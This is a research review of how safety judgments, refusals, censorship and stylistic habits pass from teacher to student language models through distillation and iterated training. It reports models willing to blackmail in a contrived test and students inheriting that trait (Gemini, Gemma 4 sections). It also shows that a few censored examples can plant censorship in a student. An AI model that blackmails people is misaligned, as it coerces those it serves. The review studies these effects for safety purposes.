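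Training a student on its teacher's answers to a wide range of prompts does not guarantee that it learns which requests the teacher refuses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on the answers that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 prompts designed to get around safety training. All three became less safe, though the change for Llama-3-8B was small enough to be chance. On a separate set of prompts, Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% before this training to 21.6% afterwards, compared with 3.1% for the teacher.

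About a third of the teacher's answers were "boundary refusals", which engage carefully with a sensitive subject but stop short of anything harmful. Removing them from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students may have learned from these answers to discuss sensitive subjects without learning where to stop. Forgetting probably contributed too, since all three students also became 5 to 8 points worse at school arithmetic. The study used only one teacher, so it could not separate the two causes.

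## Chains of several model generations

If a developer trains each new model partly on the previous one's answers, judgments on borderline cases can change in each round of distillation, and small changes can add up. Researchers who study the evolution of language and culture call this iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the one before it produced. There is a well-developed theory of where such chains end up, and several groups have tested parts of it on language models. Most of these experiments measure the use of words or grammatical forms, and only a few measure anything like an opinion.

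### Why a chain returns to the prior

The central result is about chains of ideal learners, each of which starts with a prior, meaning a probability for every hypothesis before it sees any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule using the previous learner's examples, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to write examples for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer (recounted in Zhu and Griffiths, 2024, *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*).

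The reason fits on one line. Suppose one learner's hypothesis h already follows the prior p(h), so that its data d have the overall probabilities p(d). The next learner then picks h with probability

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and chains that start elsewhere approach it. In the long run the first teacher's ruling has no influence at all.

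If learners always pick the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling, the chain settles on a peak of the prior, as Ren, Guo and colleagues show in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Suppose the prior gives 51% to a narrow reading of "facilitating" and 49% to a broad one. Both readings keep turning up in roughly those proportions when learners sample, but the broad reading eventually disappears when they always pick the most likely one.

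Ren and colleagues also consider a filter between generations. If a developer discards every example that fits certain hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among the remaining hypotheses, so the filter can determine where the chain ends. They tested the theory directly with a puzzle in which models work out which objects switch on a light. The test used prompts instead of retraining and involved no value judgments.

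### A worked chain

Suppose a teacher model permits a certain kind of request 90% of the time. Each learner starts with a prior equivalent to five such requests permitted and five refused, then updates on 40 of the previous model's rulings.

On average, 36 of the first teacher's 40 rulings say "permitted". Adding the five imaginary ones gives 41 out of 50, or 82%. The next learner sees 32.8 permissions on average and ends up at 37.8 out of 50, or 75.6%. The following generations average 70.5%, 66.4% and 63.1%. Each one keeps four-fifths of the remaining distance from 50%, so after t generations the expected share is

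50% + 40 points × 0.8ᵗ.

These are averages over many chains. In a single chain of sampling learners, the share keeps fluctuating around 50% in the long run, and it lies between 35% and 65% about two-thirds of the time.

More examples slow the fall because they reduce the prior's influence. Adding new human rulings stops the fall at a higher level. In the table, people are assumed to permit these requests 90% of the time, the same rate as the first teacher.

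| Rulings each learner sees | After 1 generation | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 from the previous model | 82% | 63% | 50% |
| 400 from the previous model | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 40, then 80, 160 and so on | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| 40, a quarter from people | 82% | 72% | 70% |
| 40, half from people | 82% | 77% | 77% |

Giving each model ten times as many examples only delays the return to 50%, but doubling the number with each generation prevents it. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove a similar result for any discrete set of languages, where it is enough to lengthen the training sessions slightly each generation. Human rulings don't restore the original 90% either. Even a learner trained only on human rulings would average 82%, because its own prior still affects its judgments.

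The direction of the pull depends on the prior. If the prior were centred on 80% instead, a teacher's 60–40 split would sharpen to about 73–27 in five generations. With a prior centred on 20%, the same split would drift towards refusal. To predict how a chain will change a borderline ruling, a developer would need to know which way the student's base model leans.

### Do language models have a prior to return to?

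In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tried to measure such a prior with a chain of prompts. They told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in another hundred. A program then simulated ten new flips at the rate GPT-4 had predicted, and the next prompt gave GPT-4 those results. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps, starting from coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this U-shaped distribution as GPT-4's prior, and it resembled the results of similar experiments with people.

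*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) points out that a model with no prior could produce chains that end at all heads or all tails just by copying proportions, so such chains don't necessarily show that the model believes coins always land the same way. Told of seven heads in ten flips, the model predicts 70 in a hundred. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might by chance include eight heads or six, and the model's next prediction shifts to match. The chain wanders this way until all ten flips land the same way, after which the prediction never changes. Because the expected proportion stays the same at each step, a chain that starts at 60% heads ends at 100% with a probability of 60% and at 0% with a probability of 40%.

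Varying the starting value is an easy way to test the two explanations against each other. A chain that returns to a prior ends up in the same place wherever it starts, while a copying chain's destination depends on its start. When Cui and Yu varied the start, GPT-4o mini behaved like the copying model, but the chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gathered around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o nearly always ended at 100% heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only at the other end. In a second task, which asked how long a man of a given age would live, all the models converged to similar answers from different starts.

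The objection therefore holds for some models on some tasks, and the models are all from 2024 or earlier. The kind of learner matters for rulings because it affects what happens to a 60–40 split between permitting and refusing. A chain of Claude-like learners would move the split back to whatever the shared prior favours. Chains of copying learners would still permit 60% of the time on average, but six in ten chains would end up always permitting and the other four always refusing.

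Chance shifts the share of each ruling faster when there is less training data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the formula for simple models that reproduce word frequencies. If a form has share p and the next generation trains on M samples, the expected share stays at p and the variance is p(1 − p)/M. For a 60–40 ruling and 40 samples, the standard deviation is nearly 8 percentage points per generation, and the average value of p(1 − p) halves in about 27 generations. With 4,000 samples, halving takes about 2,800 generations. Chance alone therefore changes rulings on common kinds of request slowly. Rulings on rare kinds are easier to lose, because in these models a form that happens to be missing from one batch never returns.

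### Model collapse

The core of what researchers call model collapse is the loss of rare outputs over generations of training on synthetic text. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe how frequent patterns become more frequent, rare ones fade and outputs grow more alike. Some definitions also include any decline in quality.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether the theory of iterated learning predicts which features of language are lost first. They ran Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B through ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them, so every generation started with the same prior. They then counted 50 types of sentence construction. In the Llama chain, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original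 diversity, as measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for an average of 4.2 generations, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Rare irregular verbs also became regular. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while the more common "went" mostly survived all ten.

Guo and colleagues studied grammar and did not ask the models to judge anything, so their evidence on irregular verbs offers only an analogy for careful exceptions to a safety rule. In both cases, a general pattern competes with a special case that appears in few examples.

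Fresh human text slows the loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, through ten generations on Wikipedia text, restarting from the pretrained weights each time. The table shows how many rare words (those outside the thousand most common) remained in the training text relative to the start. It also gives the model's perplexity on human text, which began at 47. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

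| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 89% | 52 |

With fresh text, the losses levelled off without reversing, as in the worked chain. A calculation based on chance alone predicted the rare-word losses of much simpler word-counting models to within 0.03. For OPT-125m without fresh text, it predicted that only 33% of rare words would remain. The actual share was higher, which Le attributes to the pretrained weights supplying missing words again in each generation.

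Selecting outputs between generations can help or do great harm. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on tasks such as answering questions about it, and kept the best 70%. This preserved the systematic link between sentence form and meaning, but keeping a random 70% did not. Le instead kept the half of OPT-125m's samples with the highest likelihood under the model itself. Only 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. Likelihood filters are a natural way to remove garbled text, but they would also remove unusual rulings, however well reasoned.

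### Separating the loop from other causes

Any long series of fine-tuning runs changes a model, whether people or models wrote the training text. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore compared two lineages over five generations. In the synthetic lineage, each model trained only on its predecessor's text, while in the control lineage, each trained on a fresh portion of real text with the same number of tokens and training steps. At the end, the synthetic lineage's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

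Continued training raised Pythia's perplexity from 23 to about 30 even when the training text was real, so a comparison with the original model would have overstated the harm from synthetic data. Gemma's control improved, so the same comparison would have understated the harm. These controls extend the control student to several generations, and a chain that tracks rulings needs one just as much. However, Gupte and colleagues trained each lineage only once, so they can't say how much the ratios would vary between runs.

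A software setting can also produce what looks like collapse. Sampling needs random numbers, and researchers often fix the seed that generates them so that others can repeat the experiment. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every request in a seeded batch the same random draws. If the next generation uses the same seed, it gets the same draws, which tend to select the words that training has just made more likely. Over three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99.

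Shared draws would be especially misleading for borderline rulings. A model might give "permitted" a probability of exactly 60% on each of 1,000 similar requests, with the ruling as the first word of the answer. Separate draws would produce about 600 permissions, but one shared draw would give all 1,000 requests the same ruling. A student trained on those identical rulings would seem to have sharpened its teacher's judgment, when the sampler had already removed the split before training.

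When the sampler did not reuse the same draws, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested lost diversity slowly, as the theory of gradual error predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, even though their word sequences stayed varied. Collapse is therefore real, but some of the fastest published examples may be due in large part to the sampler.

### Chains that track political leanings

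Two studies tracked political content instead of vocabulary. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and then trained ten further generations on synthetic articles. A classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before fine-tuning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% in the sixth synthetic generation, where it levelled off.

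Training on a balanced corpus did not make the model balanced, which is consistent with a pull towards GPT-2's earlier leaning. But the models always generated the most likely continuation, which could also have made their output more one-sided. The main comparison also lacked a lineage trained repeatedly on human articles. The classifier learned from ratings of whole news outlets, so the percentages measure how closely an article resembles an outlet's coverage and are weak evidence of what position GPT-2 would take on an issue.

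The text's political lean could also shift without a decline in quality. One countermeasure controlled both when the chain began with balanced articles, but failed to stop the political shift when it began with centrist ones. A developer who checks only for garbled output could miss such a shift.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, used more realistic conditions. They added fresh human text in every generation and drew each new base model at random from four small ones. They ran chains of 20 generations on tweets by US senators, starting from five mixtures between entirely right-wing and entirely left-wing, and had a Llama model rate the results.

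| Lean of the human tweets | Lean after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| strongly left or strongly right | same side, but weaker |
| moderately left | further left |
| moderately right | on the left |

Kovač and colleagues call these three regimes reduction, amplification and reversal. A single pull towards a point slightly left of neutral would produce all three. Strong leanings on either side would weaken as they approached that point, a mild left leaning would grow, and a mild right one would cross the middle. The worked chain, whose prior is a little to the left, behaves this way. GPT-2 moved right in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the point of attraction evidently depends on the models or the data. Where the middle lies also depends on what the rating model scores as neutral.

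Extreme tweets on both sides also became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. This change isn't visible in the averages. This loss of rare political opinions is the closest result in these experiments to a minority judgment disappearing. However, tweet authors choose their own subjects, so researchers can't use the tweets to follow answers to a fixed question from one generation to the next.

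Classifiers assign labels, so their output is closer in form to rulings. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wyllie and colleagues in which classifiers trained on synthetic data came to favour certain labels more strongly with each generation. But none of these studies measured moral judgments or decisions about borderline requests.

### Would rare rulings disappear too?

When a model answers a borderline request one way 60% of the time and the other way 40%, both answers are common, so neither is likely to disappear from a large dataset by chance. The split is more at risk from the pull of each new model's prior, from collecting only the most likely answers, and from any exaggeration of confidence that recurs in each generation.

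Exceptions are more likely to be lost. If one answer in a thousand shows a particular exception, a batch of 1,000 answers will lack it 37% of the time, and a batch of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. One round of training can be enough to lose a conditional rule, as happened with the student models that Mansurov and colleagues trained on sampled text. Uncommon kinds of answer, such as asking why someone wants to open a lock, can be lost in the same way.

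However, a language model might reconstruct a missing ruling from related ones or from its pretraining, because it doesn't store rulings as separate items. OPT-125m similarly kept producing rare words that chance should have removed. But a ruling recovered from pretraining is the base model's, which may differ from the first teacher's.

Broad leanings might last longer, though not indefinitely. Xie and Hu list as an open question whether traits passed on through subliminal learning persist through several rounds of distillation. If every round kept 74% of the gap between opposed teachers, as Tang and Yen's Qwen2.5-7B students did on average, 41% would remain after three rounds and 22% after five. Nobody has tested such a chain, and the proportion could easily change from round to round.

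A developer may want a ruling to disappear because the policy behind it has changed. Le studied the equivalent problem of outdated facts, using 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Each generation started from the pretrained weights in some lineages and from its predecessor's weights in others. Fresh text, which was always up to date, made up 30% of the training text.

| | Correct, no one moves | Correct, 40% move each generation | Outdated answers when 40% move |
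|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from pretrained weights | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Continue from the previous model | 65% | 28% | 21% |

Continuing from the previous model preserved far more knowledge but also far more outdated answers. If the same is true of rulings on borderline cases, a company that builds each model on the last would keep its careful exceptions longer but have more trouble removing policies it has abandoned.

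Human data offers protection only if people make up their own minds. In Le's mathematical model, people can ask the current model instead of finding out for themselves, and as more of them do, their writing contains less new information. Annotators who consult a chatbot about a difficult request would likewise add less independent judgment to the rulings. In the best case of the worked chain, half the examples come from people, which holds the ruling at 77%. If half of those people copied the previous model's answer, it would settle at 70%.

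## Evidence from released models

Companies sometimes release a student model and name its teacher, or explain how a habit passed from one version of a model to the next. These cases are more realistic than laboratory chains of small models but harder to interpret, because outsiders usually can't retrain the same student with a different teacher.

### A censoring teacher and its six students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, together with six smaller models distilled from it using about 800,000 samples. Four of the smaller models are based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. R1 avoids many subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even when people run it on their own computers.

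In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the students do the same. They gathered questions on sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three American models treated as unsafe. From the remainder, they kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. For 97% of these, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it refused the rest outright.

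The students almost never did either. From smallest to largest, the Qwen students censored 0.26%, 0.29%, 0.29% and 0.30% of the questions, and the Llama students 0.25% and 0.15%. Each student censored between 15 and 30 questions, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4%.

The researchers chose questions that R1 had already censored, so even R1 would probably censor somewhat fewer of them in a second test. But this can't explain much of the difference. When they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on each of 86 subjects.

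These questions are contested because other companies' models answer them, but most are not borderline for R1, which treats them almost uniformly. The study therefore shows what happened to a consistent judgment that other developers reject, rather than to one on which R1 was divided.

### What thirty examples can do

Naseh and colleagues trained a student model to test whether distillation could pass on the censorship. They added a few questions about Taiwan with censored answers to an existing set of 1,000 distillation samples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

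| Censored examples added | Held-out Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover varied subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, all with the same refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

The added examples also made the student censor more questions on other sensitive subjects. It increasingly answered ordinary science questions without reasoning first, so it had also learned the form of R1's censored answers and used it even where there was nothing to censor. Its scores on reasoning tests changed little. Accuracy on one mathematics test fell from 84.6% with no added examples to 81.2% with 30, while accuracy on a science test rose slightly.

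The experiment suggests that DeepSeek's students lost the censorship because their training data rarely showed it. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen students as distilled exclusively for reasoning, which would mean their data contained few political questions. Refusals tied to a rare condition also disappeared when students trained on text that seldom met the condition. But 30 examples made up almost 3% of the small training set, and the same share of 800,000 samples would be about 23,000. The researchers kept the rest of the data fixed, so the result doesn't show whether the number of examples or their share matters more.

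A student model can still inherit its teacher's judgments on a topic when its training data has no examples about that topic. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a Llama-3.2-3B base model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, the Qwen model actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in the test. A classifier found only four training answers that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. With those removed, the student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for the Llama model without this training.

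Once 660 questions about China were added, the student's denial rate depended heavily on which teacher answered them. The rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers and fell to about 5% with answers from Google's Gemma 3.

The untrained model is a weak control because it had not learned to answer questions in conversation. Conmy also notes that general political content among the 20,000 answers may have caused the transfer. Even so, the result makes it harder to attribute the R1 students' openness entirely to missing examples.

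The two studies also used different measures. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock answers, while Conmy counted denied facts. If a model trained on R1's outputs reasoned at length and then played down an event in its own words, Conmy could detect a problem that Naseh and colleagues would miss.

### Safety before and after R1

Distillation can also change how a model handles risky requests in general. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese-language safety questions to the six R1 students and to the models they take as the students' starting points. They measured how often each model refused, how often it gave a responsible answer with positive guidance, and how often it gave a harmful one.

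| Student | Refused, before → after | Responsible, before → after | Harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% → 59.0% | 49.2% → 47.1% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% → 60.5% | 62.2% → 49.0% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% → 59.4% | 63.7% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% → 62.9% | 63.3% → 52.7% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% → 59.4% | 44.7% → 50.8% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
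| Llama 70B | 52.5% → 55.1% | 50.3% → 53.8% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Refusals fell in four models, stayed the same in the smallest and rose only in the larger Llama. Responsible answers became more common in both Llamas and less common in every Qwen model. Harmful answers fell in four of the six models, so a model that refuses less often isn't necessarily more harmful. It may be giving more answers that are neither refusals nor harmful.

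The effect of distillation on refusals varied by subject, which the overall figures don't show. After distillation, all six models refused fewer questions about discrimination, but five refused more questions about violations of values, a category that includes violence and ethnic hatred. For the larger Llama, refusals in that category rose from 72% to 81%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese text before and that distillation helped them understand the questions. If so, some of the new refusals reflect better comprehension rather than more caution.

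The students also became more alike. Before distillation, their rates of responsible answers ranged from 44.7% to 63.7%, a spread of 19 points, which fell to less than 7 points afterwards. This would happen if all six had moved towards the same teacher, but any shared training set could have a similar effect.

This comparison has no control student, and distillation on harmless tasks has also reduced refusals in other model families. Zhang and colleagues also compare the students with instruction-trained models. If DeepSeek started some of its students from pretrained models without that training, those students never had some of the safety behaviour they appear to have lost.

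### How goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail a habit that passed between versions of the company's own models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By these figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere, though a third of them came from outside it.

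During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of these creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it.

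The habit could then reach the next model through its training data. Developers often reuse answers written during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

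This evidence shows a plausible route by which a reward meant for one setting affects others and reused answers carry the effect into a new model. However, it concerns a habit of style and isn't direct evidence about values. OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused answers, so how much they contributed remains uncertain.

A preference on borderline requests could travel by the same route, but no search for a telltale word like "goblin" would find it.

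### Hereditary traits in Gemini

Google has studied traits that persist across versions of Gemini and calls them hereditary. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models, but for Gemini it means the choice of who writes the example answers could matter a great deal.

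Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with answers from different teacher models. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The researchers focused on two traits, which were date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test.

Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the models that had written Olmo's original data did. Because the prompts and the student model stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence of inheritance than a resemblance between two finished models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, which counts against ordinary subliminal learning as the explanation.

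The students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told that an answer was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

The researchers then tried to remove the traits. For date confusion, they targeted the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Deleting these prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the original Olmo answers removed the behaviour. Deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to answer such prompts, so it can extend what it learned from the teacher's other answers, whereas replacement gives it different answers to learn from.

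Conmy found the same pattern with Gemma 4 as the teacher and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as the student. Gemma 4 blackmailed almost every time, and training on its outputs raised the student's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, but replacing the teacher's answers to them with another model's reduced it to 9%. A smaller Qwen base model learned almost no blackmail from the same teacher, so the result also depends on the student.

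This suggests that a developer who distrusts a teacher's judgment on borderline requests should do more than delete the doubtful examples. The student will still have to rule on such requests, and the teacher's remaining answers may influence its rulings. However, neither trait is itself a borderline judgment, and the replacement answers came from models that mostly lacked the trait.

### Recognising a teacher by its habits

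When a developer doesn't disclose its training data, researchers can look for signs of distillation in a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues do this with customer-service agents that use software tools, for example to change a flight or exchange an item. Some tool calls are necessary to complete a task, so all successful agents make them. The researchers count a tool as optional if only some successful agents use it, and measure how often two models make the same optional choices.

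In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 both looked up a customer by email first, while GPT-5 searched directly by name and postcode. All three completed the task. An optional tool call is like a judgment on a borderline case because the instructions leave the choice open, so the result depends on the model's own tendencies.

Of the 18 models tested, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its optional choices. It agreed with Sonnet on 82.6% of them, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. On the full measure, which also covers the order of tool calls and the reuse of their results, Opus was slightly closer to Sonnet, at 83.0% compared with 82.7% for Kimi-K2.

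To check the measure, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 examples of Claude's work. For comparison, they used DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs Qwen had not been trained on.

| Similarity of the student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| to Claude, tool-use measure | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| to DeepSeek-R1, tool-use measure | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| to Claude, older graph measure | 0.42 | 0.65 |
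| to DeepSeek-R1, older graph measure | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The older measure, which compares the whole pattern of tool calls, showed the student becoming more similar to both models, probably because it had become better at the tasks. The new measure rose only for the actual teacher, so it can detect a change caused by distillation when researchers have the same model before and after.

Identifying an unknown teacher from a finished model is much harder. With reasoning mode off, Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude on only 70.2% of optional choices, a drop of more than 12 points. The gap between Kimi-K2 and Opus was less than 2 points. Yang and colleagues say the resemblance is stable whether or not the models succeed, but on tasks both models failed, Kimi-K2's optional choices matched GPT-5's slightly more often than Claude's.

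The controlled check shows that distillation can cause similarity, but it doesn't show that similar models are related by distillation. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs of models are teacher and student, and a test flags nine of them. If it also flags 18 of the other 90 pairs, only a third of the flagged pairs are genuine. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for released models.

### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

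Models from different companies give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two exam leaderboards, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so errors chosen at random would match a third of the time. They matched 60% of the time. On the other, with 349 models, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

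Having the same developer explained only part of this, raising agreement by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. More accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. Occasionally two models match so closely that a direct connection seems likely. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

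Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement between models, because almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, using how often other models' wrong answers coincided. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they still found excess agreement.

They also compared the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts by compressing them. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share more patterns. Pairs of models whose writing shared the most patterns had an average excess agreement of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs averaged 0.09. The link remained after the researchers controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. However, their baseline uses each model's overall error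 rate, so questions that are hard for every model may account for some of the excess.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how much the models share, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would be wrong by 50 percentage points in the same direction every time, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if neither had learned anything from the other.

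Spiro suggests that the models resemble each other because they learned from much of the same web text and were trained in similar ways to be helpful. Human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern across subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, although that correlation is based on only five subject categories. Models may therefore have absorbed some of the same human biases independently.

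A model can also learn from another model without anyone intending it. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that newer pretraining data contains more text written by language models, which probably lets a model associate a writing style with a model's name. A new model could inherit some of Claude's or ChatGPT's habits from public web pages, even if its developer never collected their answers for distillation.

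The same explanations apply to borderline rulings. If two released models both permit the lock-picking request 70% of the time, one may have been trained on the other's outputs, both may have been trained on a third model's outputs, or both may have been trained on the same arguments from the web. The similarity doesn't show which model, if either, influenced the other. The developer is best placed to find out, because it can retrain the same student with a different teacher.
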